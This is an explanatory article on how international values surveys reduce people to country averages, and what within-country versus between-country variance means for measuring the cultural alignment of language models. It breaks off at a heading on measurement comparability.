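# Value differences within and between countries, and the nation as a unit of cultural alignment for language models

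## How surveys turn people into country scores

In research on language models (programs such as ChatGPT that generate text), cultural alignment means how closely a model's answers match those of a human group, usually a country. Researchers typically measure it by asking the model questions from an international values survey and comparing its answers with the average answer of each country's respondents.

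A model can match a country's average answer and still answer differently from most of the people who live there. One World Values Survey question is whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The American answers from 2017, listed in the International Household Survey Network's catalogue (IHSN, *World Values Survey*, 2024), have a mean of about 6.5. A model that answered 6 or 7 would be as close to that mean as a whole number can be, but it would agree with fewer than 9% of the Americans who answered. About 35% of them chose 10, 17% chose 1 and another 17% chose 5. On average, their answers were three points away from 6.5, on a scale that spans nine. (These figures come from raw counts, without the weights that survey researchers use to correct a sample.) The proportion of people choosing each answer is called the answer distribution, and the mean gives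 very little idea of it.

### The surveys and their questions

The World Values Survey (WVS) has polled national samples on religion, politics, family and morality since 1981. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, puts the total at over 450,000 respondents in 120 countries. National teams do the fieldwork in waves. In the seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, the WVS and its sister programme, the European Values Study, surveyed more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. An eighth wave began in January 2024, with plans to cover over 80 countries (World Values Survey, 2025). In a typical question, respondents look at a card and state whether homosexuality "can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between", as reproduced in Our World in Data's *Share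 of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025).

The European Social Survey (ESS) is a similar programme for Europe. It has included a short values scale by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz since its first round. Up to Round 11, the scale had 21 items. Each item described a person in two sentences, and respondents rated how much that person was like them. Round 12, in 2025–26, introduced a replacement with 20 shorter items, such as "It is important to this person to develop their own opinions." Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe the new version in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, so researchers who use ESS values data need to state which version they used.

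The older ESS scale is a shortened version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 40 such portraits. One describes a woman to whom it is important "never to annoy anyone". Schwartz's earlier instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, is more abstract. Respondents rate named values, such as "equality" or "wealth", each with a short explanation, as guiding principles in their own lives. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the abstract survey presupposes that people have articulated their values to themselves, while the portraits only require them to recognise someone similar.

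The surveys also differ in whom they sample. The WVS and the ESS aim to cover whole national populations. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) reports the first large body of data from the Schwartz Value Survey, which came from 25,863 people in 44 countries. Of its 97 samples, 83 consisted of schoolteachers or university students. Matching occupations in this way makes countries easier to compare, but a country's average is then the average of its teachers or students, and the data probably understate how much the country's residents disagree.

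Country averages are comparable only if a question measures the same thing in the same way in each country, a condition called measurement comparability or measurement invariance. Both translation and the interview setting can affect this. For his own questionnaires, Schwartz had a bilingual person who had not seen the original translate each version back into English, and the process usually took three or more rounds. WVS teams must translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. According to the WVS, most interviews in its seventh wave took place face to face, while Americans answered online or by telephone. Some people may answer a question about homosexuality differently in front of an interviewer.

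### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. He derived ten of them from three things every human group must deal with: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of the group. For each value, the table summarizes the goal and gives an item from the new ESS scale, quoted from Sommer and colleagues.

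| Value | Goal | "It is important to this person…" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | to make their own decisions about their life |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | to have all sorts of new experiences |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | to enjoy life's pleasures |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | to be very successful |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | to be wealthy |
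| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | to be personally safe and secure |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that could upset others or break norms | never to violate rules or regulations |
| Tradition | Acceptance of inherited customs and ideas | to follow traditions |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | to help the people close to them |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | to be tolerant towards all kinds of people and groups |

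The table lists the values in the order Schwartz arranges them around a circle, so universalism, in the last row, sits next to self-direction, in the first. Neighbouring values are compatible, and one action can often serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement conflicts with benevolence, for example, because someone absorbed in personal success has less time for people who need help. Two axes summarise these oppositions. One runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism falls between openness and self-enhancement. A later revision of the theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

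Because most people approve of most of these goals, raw ratings are less informative than value priorities, the relative importance a person gives to each goal. Researchers often estimate these priorities by subtracting a person's average rating across all items from their rating of each value. If two people both rate tradition 5, but one averages 4 overall and the other averages 5.5, their priorities for tradition are +1 and −0.5. A country's score on each value is the average priority among its respondents, so ten values give a profile of ten numbers.

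### One point per country on the Inglehart–Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel compress survey answers much further. Their world map uses data from the WVS and the European Values Study to place each country at a single point on two axes. Researchers have since placed language models on the map too.

The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Societies near the traditional end emphasise religion, national pride, obedience and respect for authority. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. Societies near the survival end emphasise order, economic security and conformity, while those near the self-expression end emphasise participation, tolerance, trust and quality of life. Rich countries tend to lie towards the upper right and poor ones towards the lower left.

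Ten indicators lie behind the classic version, and *Inglehart's values*, a short guide to them, gives the wording. Five belong to the vertical axis:

- how important God is in the respondent's life
- whether abortion is justifiable
- how proud the respondent is of their nationality
- whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing
- an index of the qualities children should learn at home, which sets obedience and religious faith against independence and perseverance

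Five belong to the horizontal axis:

- how happy the respondent is
- whether they have signed a petition or might do so
- whether homosexuality is justifiable
- whether most people can be trusted
- an index of national priorities, which sets order and stable prices against free speech and a greater say for citizens

To map these answers, a researcher codes each one as a number and puts the ten indicators on a common scale. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated variables with a few weighted sums, supplies a weight for each indicator on each axis. Multiplying the indicators by their weights and adding the results gives two coordinates. The researcher can average the respondents' answers first, or calculate a position for every respondent and average those. Missing answers aside, the result is the same, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of weighted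 sums. Every person in the sample therefore has a place on the map, at least implicitly. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) acknowledges that individual Italians can fall anywhere on the map, but Italy is shown as a single dot. Similarly, an American who answers 1 on homosexuality and another who answers 10 are both averaged into the country's 6.5.

The axes themselves also come from country-level data. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Inglehart and Welzel trace them to an analysis of aggregated data from 43 societies. The axes therefore describe how countries differ, and people within a country may differ along other dimensions. Inglehart and Welzel also report that the two axes explain more than 70% of the cross-national variance in the ten indicators. This figure measures how well the axes summarise differences among country averages, not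 how large those differences are compared with differences among individuals.

### Within-country and between-country variance

Answering that takes a different calculation. Variance is the average squared distance from a mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Any person's answer splits into three parts:

answer = overall average + (country average − overall average) + (answer − country average)

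The spread of the middle part is the between-country variance, which measures how widely country averages lie around the overall average. The spread of the last part is the within-country variance, which measures how widely people in the same country lie around that country's average. The two add up to the total variance, and their proportion gives the country share:

country share = between / (between + within)

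Statisticians call this the intraclass correlation (ICC). At 0% every country has the same average, and at 100% everyone in a country gives the same answer.

Adding Germany to the American figures above makes a two-country example. The German counts in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) give a mean of about 7.9 and a standard deviation of 3.1 on the homosexuality question, compared with 6.5 and 3.4 in the United States. If both countries count equally, each mean is 0.68 points from the midpoint between them, so the between-country variance is 0.68², or 0.46. The within-country variance is the mean of 11.6 and 9.5, or about 10.5. The country share of the total variance is therefore roughly 4%. If one German and one American are picked at random from these samples, the German gives the higher answer about half the time, the American does about a quarter of the time, and they tie the rest of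 the time.

The country share depends on both the question and the set of countries compared. Comparing only two wealthy Western countries favors a low share, and adding a country where nearly everyone answers "never" would raise it considerably.

The country share also depends on the quality of the measurement. Random error, such as a misread item or a careless tick, makes people in the same country look more different than they are, but largely cancels out of the country's average. According to the notes to *Differences in work values* (2014), error therefore inflates the within-country part and lowers the country share. The effect can be sizeable with short scales. Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.57 for the 21-item portrait scale, which, taken at face value, means that 43% of the variance within a sample is noise. An observed country share of 10% would then be about 16% after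 removing the noise. This probably overcorrects, because the two or three items behind each value cover different sides of it, and some of their disagreement is real. Flawed translation has the opposite effect, because it shifts a whole country's answers together and so looks like a cultural difference.

Within-country variance also differs from country to country, although the formula uses a single average for it. *An overview of Hofstede-inspired country-level culture research in international business since 2006* (Beugelsdijk, Kostova and Roth, 2017) treats the standard deviation of a country's value scores as a measure of national consensus. It reports a correlation of −0.58 between this standard deviation and cultural tightness, which is the strength of a country's social norms and its intolerance of deviance. People in tight cultures therefore tend to agree more about values, and a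 country's average describes its residents better in some countries than in others.

### What a country share of 10% means

Ten percent is a realistic figure for the share of variation in values that is between countries. *Differences in work values* reports that about 85% of the variation in work values is within countries, which leaves about 15% between them. A 2011 comparison of three value surveys also found more variation within countries than between them, a pattern that the psychologist Greenfield (2013) relates to socioeconomic differences.

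If the total variance is 1, with 0.1 between countries and 0.9 within them, the between-country standard deviation is 0.32 and the within-country standard deviation is 0.95. If one country's average is one between-country standard deviation above the overall mean and another's is one below, the two averages are 0.63 apart. That is a large gap for two countries, and they would look clearly separate on a map of country averages.

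Individuals from the two countries are harder to rank than the countries themselves. The gap of 0.63 is only two-thirds of the within-country standard deviation of 0.95. If answers in each country follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the two distributions overlap by about 74%. The difference between a random person from the higher-scoring country and a random person from the lower-scoring one then has a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.95 × √2, or 1.34. A guess from nationality alone that the first person scores higher would therefore be right about 68% of the time.

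The same variances give the expected squared gap between two people. For two random people from one country, it is twice the within-country variance, or 1.8. For two random people from different countries, the gap also includes twice the between-country variance, which brings it to 2.0. By this measure, people from different countries are on average only slightly further apart than people from the same country.

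The same arithmetic answers the opening question for a model. The expected squared distance between a model's answer and a random resident's is

within-country variance + (model's answer − country average)²

If a model matches the country average exactly, the second term is zero and the expected squared distance is 0.9. If a model gives everyone the world average, the expected squared distance is 1.0, averaged over countries. Matching every country's average therefore reduces the squared distance to individual people by 10%, which is the country share, and reduces its square root by only about 5% (from 1 to 0.95).

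A gap of 0.63 is still not trivial, because differences in averages matter more at the extremes. In the higher-scoring country, about 10.6% of people score more than 1.5 above the overall mean, nearly four times the 2.8% in the lower-scoring one. That may matter a great deal for a referendum or a protest movement, even though the typical resident of either country would fit comfortably in the other.

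### The ecological fallacy

Country averages can also mislead about how attitudes are related among individuals. The ecological fallacy is inferring something about individuals from a pattern that holds only among group averages. Inglehart and Welzel credit the classic statement of it to William Robinson, who pointed out in 1950 that two variables can be related differently among individuals than among groups.

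An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Three countries have three respondents each, and every respondent has one score for interest in politics and one for trust in strangers.

| Country | Respondents (interest, trust) | Country average |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| B | (3, 5), (4, 4), (5, 3) | (4, 4) |
| C | (5, 7), (6, 6), (7, 5) | (6, 6) |

Interest and trust have a perfect positive correlation across the three country averages but a perfect negative correlation within every country. A researcher who had only the right-hand column would expect the citizen of B who scores 5 on interest to score 5 on trust as well, but that citizen scores 3.

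This error is easy to make with the map's axes. Trust, happiness and tolerance of homosexuality share an axis because they rise together across countries, but only individual answers can show whether more trusting Americans are also more tolerant. Schwartz separates the individual and country levels, using ten values to describe people and a different set of seven to describe cultures. Inglehart and Welzel also accept Robinson's warning, but they deny that it is a reason to reject averaging in general, since income per head is also an average and few social scientists object to it.

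## Three value surveys compared in 2011

Schwartz and the psychologist Ronald Fischer calculated the country share for Schwartz's ten values in *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011), using the answers of 169,214 people from three separate surveys. Country accounted for only 2 to 12% of the variance on average, and the rest was within countries, according to Hanel (2016) in *Human values and value instantiations*, a doctoral thesis on similarities between countries. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that there is more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries, and that strong claims about culture determining people's values are wrong.

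### Why three surveys are better than one

Each data set measured values in a different way, and the samples differed too.

| Questionnaire | Respondents | Countries | Number of people | Average per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | Students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 | 626 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Representative national samples | 19, all European | 42,359 | 2,229 |
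| World Values Survey | Representative national samples | 62 | 84,887 | 1,369 |

Any one of these data sets could give a misleading country share. Samples of teachers probably understate the disagreement within a country, which raises the country share. University students may also resemble each other across borders more than their parents do, which would lower it. The European data cover whole populations, but the countries are neighbours with much shared history, and this reduces both the variance between countries and the country share.

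The similarity of European countries could explain a low share in the European data, but not in the data from 62 countries around the world. The diversity of national populations can't explain a low share among teachers. The questionnaires also set different tasks. Rating "equality" as a guiding principle is quite different from recognising oneself in a portrait, so a quirk of one task is unlikely to turn up in the other. All three sets share the limitation that they rely on people's descriptions of themselves.

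Correcting for random error would somewhat raise the shares of variance between countries. With Schwartz's reliability figure for the 21-item portraits, 12% would become about 19%, still leaving about four-fifths of the variance within countries.

### Differences between countries and agreement within them

A low country share can arise in two different situations. In the invented example below, people in two equally large countries rate two values on a scale from 1 to 6.

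| Value | Average in A | Average in B | Standard deviation within each country | Country share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.8% |
| Adventure | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.8% |

The country share is the same for both values, because in each case the gap between the averages is 0.4 of a standard deviation. But nearly everyone in both countries thinks honesty is important, while people within each country disagree widely about adventure. Because the country share alone can't distinguish these cases, Fischer and Schwartz asked both how much value priorities vary across countries and how much people within a country share them.

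Many psychologists define culture as a system of meanings that the members of a society share. For a value to measure culture in this sense, people in the same country must largely agree about it, and country averages must be far apart.

Most values did not show this combination. Fischer and Schwartz found high importance and high consensus everywhere, like honesty in the example, only for values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence, which self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, treats as basic psychological needs. The nearest values in Schwartz's list are self-direction for autonomy and benevolence for relatedness. In an earlier comparison of samples from 56 countries, *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) found that people generally rated benevolence, self-direction and universalism highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest.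 If people almost everywhere care more about their friends than about power, this preference is little help in telling where someone lives.

Only conformity values showed a pattern that made them good candidates for measuring culture as a shared system of meanings. One plausible reason is that conformity depends on other people's expectations and people enforce rules on each other, whereas a person can enjoy excitement without others' agreement. Schwartz's later theory of culture instead locates culture outside individual minds, so it doesn't require people to agree.

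Some later researchers have read the 2011 results differently. *Burnout among psychotherapists*, a survey of therapists in 12 European countries during the coronavirus pandemic, cites the results as evidence that consensus within countries is very low and that people differ in their values wherever they come from. This fairly describes a value like adventure in the example, but it is hard to reconcile with the high consensus that Fischer and Schwartz report for autonomy, relatedness and competence.

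Agreement within a country matters to anyone who uses its average to describe its people. Wright and Van de Voorde (2007), in their human resource management paper *Multi-Level Issues in International HRM*, discuss two ways of building a group score from individual answers. An additive model averages the answers, however much they vary. A direct consensus model also averages them, but requires evidence that group members agree. Wright and Van de Voorde argue that most cross-cultural research uses the additive model, even where its conclusions assume consensus. A national score for self-direction might meet the consensus requirement, but it would be high in nearly every country.

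### Reference groups and response styles

The share of variance explained by country could also be small because of how people fill in questionnaires. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out two such explanations for their results, reference-group effects and response styles.

A reference-group effect occurs when people rate themselves against those around them. In a country where nearly everyone obeys their parents, a moderately obedient person may describe themselves as rebellious. The same person might say they are dutiful in a more relaxed country. The effect makes country averages more similar but preserves the differences between people in the same country.

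The effect could be large. Suppose a country's true average is above or below the world average, and its respondents unconsciously discount half of that difference. Every gap between country averages then halves, and the between-country variance, which uses squared distances, falls to a quarter. A true country share of 20% would appear as about 6%:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80) = 5.9%

Evidence from outside the questionnaires counts against the extreme version of this effect, in which people discount their country's average completely. Hanel notes that country averages on value surveys correlate strongly with national statistics on matters such as economic development and corruption. A complete discount would eliminate those correlations. A partial discount is harder to exclude, because halving every country's deviation would leave the correlations unchanged. The result for conformity is also relevant.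 People seem especially likely to compare themselves with their neighbours when they judge how well they follow rules, yet conformity was the value that looked most like a national trait.

A response style is a habit of using the rating scale in a certain way, whatever the question. Some people choose high numbers throughout, and others avoid the ends of the scale. When people in the same country have different habits, their answers vary for reasons unrelated to values, which inflates the within-country variance. When habits differ between countries, they can hide a real difference in values. If people in country A value tradition one point more than people in country B but rate everything one point lower, the two countries' average ratings for tradition will be equal. Differing habits can also create a difference where none exists, so response styles don't always shrink the share of variance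 that lies between countries.

Subtracting each person's average rating, the usual correction, removes any habit of rating everything higher or lower by the same amount. It doesn't remove a preference for extreme answers, because that spreads the ratings out instead of shifting them. Researchers can correct for this by also dividing by the standard deviation of each person's ratings, but that erases real differences too, since some people do have stronger priorities than others.

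### Hofstede's data on work values

Gerhart and Fang (2005), in *National culture and human resource management*, reanalysed the data behind one of the best-known sets of national culture scores and found that country explained only a small percentage of the variance in individuals' values. Gerhart (2008) later summarised this result in *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?* The data came from surveys of employees at the computer company IBM. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede had used the country averages to define dimensions of national culture, such as individualism and power distance (the acceptance of unequal power), and managers and researchers have relied on the scores for decades.

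Hofstede's own analyses had suggested clear national differences. But Wright and Van de Voorde explain that he mainly tested whether the differences between country averages were statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would easily produce. With thousands of respondents, a tiny difference can be significant even when country explains very little of the variance.

Hofstede answered this kind of criticism in a 1980 passage that Wright and Van de Voorde quote, where he argues that small shifts in group averages may still have considerable consequences for group behaviour and institutions. This can be true even if country explains little of the variation in values, since modest shifts matter most at the extremes, but it does not justify predicting an individual employee's values from their nationality.

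The IBM result doesn't transfer directly to whole populations, because one company hired and trained all the respondents, which could have reduced the differences both between and within countries. Gerhart also points out that countries differ in their laws, institutions and economies as well as their cultures, so in any survey the share explained by country is an upper limit on the share explained by national culture.

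Personality research gives similar figures. *The economics of global personality diversity* (2025) reports country shares for 30 facets, the narrower traits that make up the five broad dimensions of personality. The median share was 3.3%.

### Why an overlap is not a variance share

*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) reports another prominent figure, an overlap of more than 90%. It uses WVS answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries on 22 variables, including Schwartz's ten values, trust and moral attitudes. For each variable, it compares pairs of groups, such as men and women or Americans and Yemenis, and estimates how much their answer distributions overlap.

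The calculation starts from Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, then

overlap = 2 × Φ(−|d| / 2)

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A d of 0.2 gives an overlap of 92%, a d of 0.5 gives 80%, and a d of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, still gives 69%. Hanel and colleagues checked the formula against a count of matching answers that doesn't assume a bell curve, and the two differed by only two percentage points on average.

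The average overlap across all comparisons was 93%, but it varied among the six kinds of groups compared. Men and women overlapped by 97% on average, and groups that differed in age, education or income overlapped by 96%. The average was 91% for religious denominations and 84% for countries, the lowest of the six. Depending on the variable, the average for countries ranged from 71% to 90%.

Although country explains little, it separated people more than the other five groupings did. The comparison somewhat favours country, because the WVS asked people to place their household income relative to others in their own country. The gap between rich and poor countries therefore counted as a difference in country rather than income.

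It would be a mistake to subtract an overlap of 93% from 100% and conclude that the country share is 7%. Trust in science among Americans and Yemenis shows why. Yemenis had more trust on average, with a d of 0.51, and the difference was highly significant (p < 0.0001). The two groups overlapped by 80%. To find the country share, set the within-country variance to 1 and count both countries equally. Each average is then d/2 from the midpoint, so the between-country variance is d²/4 and

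country share = d² / (d² + 4) = 0.26 / 4.26 = 6%

The same gap is thus highly statistically significant, but a fifth of each distribution lies outside the overlap, and the gap accounts for 6% of the variance.

With many countries, the average overlap depends on how the country averages are distributed. If they follow a bell curve and opinions vary equally within every country, the country share determines the average gap and overlap between two randomly chosen countries.

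| Country share | Average gap (Cohen's d) | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.16 | 94% |
| 5% | 0.26 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.38 | 85% |
| 12% | 0.42 | 84% |
| 20% | 0.56 | 78% |
| 50% | 1.13 | 61% |

By this conversion, the 2 to 12% of variance that country explained in the 2011 study corresponds to average overlaps of 94 to 84%. The 84% that Hanel and colleagues found for countries is at the low end of this range, which makes sense because their variables included moral questions as well as values. The two studies therefore agree quite well. The table also shows that two random countries would still overlap by about 61% even if country explained half of all variance.

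Some pairs of countries differ much more than the average suggests. One of the 22 variables combined questions about whether personal and sexual behaviours, including abortion and homosexuality, are justifiable. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average was 1.6 in Pakistan and 6.7 in the Netherlands, and the most distant pair of countries overlapped by only 6%. Any habits WVS respondents have in using rating scales evidently don't prevent large differences between countries from appearing in the results.

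A low overlap doesn't always mean that two populations hold opposing views. Indians' and Libyans' answers on trust in science overlapped by 42%, but the median answer was on the trusting side of the scale in both countries (6.3 out of 10 in India and 9.7 in Libya). Hanel and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the difference between the medians as a percentage of the scale's full length, which was 37% for India and Libya.

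Charts of averages can make groups look more different than they are. In an experiment with 291 people, Hanel and colleagues showed simulated results for two groups with a true overlap of 80%. Participants who saw two overlapping curves estimated the similarity at 78% on average, while those who saw a bar chart of the averages estimated it at 65%.

### Abstract values and concrete questions

Countries may also agree about values because the questions are abstract. Hanel illustrates this with European Social Survey data comparing Turkey with 30 other countries. One item asked how important it was that everyone is treated equally and has equal opportunities. The Turkish average was almost identical to the average elsewhere (d = 0.05). Another asked whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Turkish respondents agreed far more often (d = 1.24), which implies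 an overlap of about 54% between their answers and those from the other countries.

In Turkey, people who placed more importance on equality were slightly more likely to favour giving scarce jobs to men, while in the other countries they were slightly less likely to. These correlations were weak, but they suggest that people can endorse the same value while disagreeing about whom it applies to.

Vague wording does not seem to fully explain the low country shares. Hanel asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for concrete examples of 23 values, and their answers still varied more within countries than between them. Some examples did differ by country. Protecting one's family, for instance, might mean physical safety in a country with many murders and good schooling in a safer one. Most of the participants were students, so the study may have missed some differences among the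 wider populations, both within and between the three countries.

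## Which questions divide countries and which divide neighbours

Opinions about sex and religion differ between countries much more than Schwartz's ten values do. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) calculates the country share for 243 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, using the answers of 87,882 people in 59 countries, and averages the shares by topic. The table's last column converts each average into the expected overlap between two randomly chosen countries, assuming bell curves of equal width.

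| Topic | Country share | Within countries | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 69% | 72% |
| Religion | 26% | 74% | 75% |
| Corruption | 17% | 83% | 80% |
| Migration | 17% | 83% | 80% |
| Economy | 13% | 87% | 83% |
| Trust | 11% | 89% | 84% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 91% | 86% |

Even on sexuality, 69% of the variance is within countries. The expected squared gap between two people from the same country is 69% of that between two people from different countries, so the root-mean-square gap is 83% as large. Differences between countries accounted for no more than 50% of the variance on any question in the survey.

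Matching a language model to each country helps more on some topics than others. A model that gave each country's average instead of the world average would reduce its squared distance to individual people by 31% on sexuality but only 9% on science and technology.

Membership of organisations and the qualities that children should learn at home also had average country shares below 10%. The form of the questions may partly explain this. Respondents pick children's qualities from a list, so each quality is a yes/no question, and yes/no answers vary a lot within any country that is not nearly unanimous. If 35% of people choose obedience in one country and 65% in another, the between-country variance is 0.15², or 0.0225, and the within-country variance is 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.2275. The country share is then 9%, despite a gap of 30 percentage points.

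A question can have a low country share even when neighbours agree on it. People nearly everywhere say that family is important, so answers to that question differ little between countries or between neighbours. In another WVS question, listed by IHSN, people choose a point from 1 to 10 between making incomes more equal and giving greater incentives to individuals, which leaves neighbours far more room to differ.

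### Why economic values have two figures

Economic values have a country share of 13% in the table but less than 10% elsewhere in the study, because Palikot and colleagues sorted the questions in two ways. The lower figure covers the questions that the WVS lists under economic values. The higher figure covers questions from any part of the questionnaire that at least 60% of 20 judges assigned to economic values, one of seven topics.

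This can change the result. For example, if a heading contains six questions with an average share of 9% and the judges add three with an average of 21%, the topic's average rises to 13%, although the share for each question is the same as before. The judges were all graduates from English-speaking countries, and people elsewhere might have grouped the questions differently. The figure for trust comes from the WVS's own headings, and the other six in the table come from the judges. The highest figure in the study is for sexuality, a topic that the researchers created and that has no section in the questionnaire.

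After seeing the results, Palikot and colleagues suggested three reasons why countries differ more on some topics than others. Older areas of life have had more time to diverge, areas that depend on many factors may vary more, and evolution constrains some values more than others. Children die without care, for instance, so it makes sense that people value family everywhere, whereas a society can survive with many different sexual codes. Each explanation fails for some topics. For example, neither age nor complexity explains why people in different countries want such similar qualities in children.

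The wording of the questions may matter as much as the topic. Palikot and colleagues expect that nearly everyone would say yes if the WVS asked whether they want a fulfilling sex life. The 31% applies to the questions the WVS asks, many of which are about whether contested behaviour is acceptable.

### The ratio of between-country to within-country variation

Palikot and colleagues also used a second test, which divides the variation between countries by the variation within them. The ratio, called E, uses standard deviations instead of variances, so

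E = √(country share / (1 − country share))

By convention, researchers attribute the variation mainly to individuals if E is below 0.58, mainly to countries if it is above 1.73, and to both if it is in between. If the two standard deviations are drawn as the perpendicular sides of a right-angled triangle, E is the tangent of one of its angles, and the cut-offs correspond to angles of 30 and 60 degrees. At the lower cut-off, the between-country variance is a third of the within-country variance, so the country share is 25%. At the upper cut-off, the country share is 75%.

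By this test, only sexuality (E = 0.67) and religion (0.59) have topic averages in the middle range. Corruption and migration, both at 0.45, count as mainly individual. But Palikot and colleagues describe any country share above 15% as high, so corruption's 17% is a high share even though the topic counts as mainly individual by this test. The labels depend on conventions, so the percentages are more informative.

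The two methods' results correlated at .98, but this is weak evidence that the findings are robust, because E can be calculated directly from the country share and rises whenever the share does.

### How the choice of countries and questions changes the result

The ranking of questions barely changed when Palikot and colleagues replaced countries with 3,524 towns and other residential areas, 791 regions or seven cultural zones (groups of countries), with all correlations above .92. Some of this agreement is automatic, since towns lie within regions, regions within countries and countries within zones. If Swedes and Pakistanis disagree about divorce, answers will also differ between Swedish and Pakistani towns. The correlations also don't measure whether the shares changed in size, because they would be perfect even if every share doubled when towns replaced countries.

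Changing the set of countries had a much larger effect. The World Values Survey Association's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset* (2020) adds data from the European Values Study, for a total of 147,260 people in 88 countries. It has only 139 usable questions, because the two programmes share just part of their questionnaires. The country shares in the two data sets correlated at .60, so the shares in one predict about 36% of the variation in the other.

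An invented example shows how including more European countries can change the ranking of the questions. Suppose the variance within every country is 1. On question A, all European countries average 1 and all others average 0. On question B, all European countries have the same average, and the other countries' averages vary around that average with a variance of 0.3.

| Question | Country share if a fifth of countries are European | Country share if half are European |
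|---|---|---|
| A: Europe differs from the rest | 14% | 20% |
| B: the rest differ among themselves | 19% | 13% |

The order of the two questions reverses, although no one's answers have changed. Palikot and colleagues rely mainly on the smaller data set because it is less dominated by Western countries. It still isn't a random sample of the world's people, and in this kind of calculation a small country counts about as much as China.

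The mix of questions matters in the same way. Given the topic averages above, a survey of eight questions about science and two about sexuality would have an average country share of 13%. Reversing those numbers would raise it to 27%.

This helps to explain why published figures are so far apart. Palikot and colleagues cite estimates of culture's influence that range from 2%, in Gerhart and Fang's work on the IBM data, to 36%. In Fischer and Schwartz's 2011 comparison, country explained about 25% of the variance for being devout, compared with 2 to 12% for values on average. The 25% is close to the newer study's figure of 26% for religion.

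### Growing differences since 1981

Country averages have moved apart on several of the topics that already divide countries most. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed 40 questions that the WVS asked in all seven waves, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They rescaled the answers to each question from 0 to 1, averaged them by country and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages (the square root of the between-country variance) in each wave.

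The standard deviation tended to rise over time for 27 of the 40 questions, and it rose most for those about tolerance and self-expression. Between the first and last waves, it increased by 141% for the acceptability of homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. Most of the increase came in the first five waves.

Countries can diverge while moving in the same direction. GDP per person was about $25,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong in 2000 and roughly doubled in each over the next two decades. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Average views in Europe, the Americas and Oceania generally became more permissive on the most divisive questions, while those in Asia and Africa were fairly stable.

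The WVS has added many countries since 1981, which could widen the spread of values even if no country changed. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated their analysis with the 18 countries that took part in at least five waves, and still found divergence. In a fixed group of 33 countries, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no significant change after that. Changes in a single country call for more caution, because common measures of culture based on the WVS fluctuate substantially within countries (Zanella and Bellani, 2019, *The Volatility of Survey Measures of Culture and Its Consequences*).

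Wider gaps between country averages raise the country share only if disagreement within countries doesn't grow as fast. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in this disagreement, which rose in some countries and fell in others. If it stayed constant on homosexuality, a question with a country share of 31% now would have started at about 7%, because a 141% increase multiplies the standard deviation of country averages by 2.41 and the between-country variance by 5.8.

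Most questions changed far less. Across all 40, the standard deviation of country averages rose by about 0.004 per wave, or 0.024 from the first wave to the seventh. By comparison, a yes/no question that splits a country evenly has a within-country standard deviation of 0.5.

Even when two countries diverge sharply on a question, most of the variance can remain within them. When the WVS first surveyed Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%. The country share of the variance for this pair rose from about 0.5% to 11%, leaving 89% between people of the same nationality.

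Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries with more internal agreement tend to have averages further from the global median. Sweden, Norway, China and Ghana are examples, while India and South Africa have more internal disagreement and more typical averages. This is partly because a country's average can be close to the end of a scale only if most of its people give similar answers. A country's average therefore tends to describe its people best when it is far from the global median.

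### The dispute over measurement comparability

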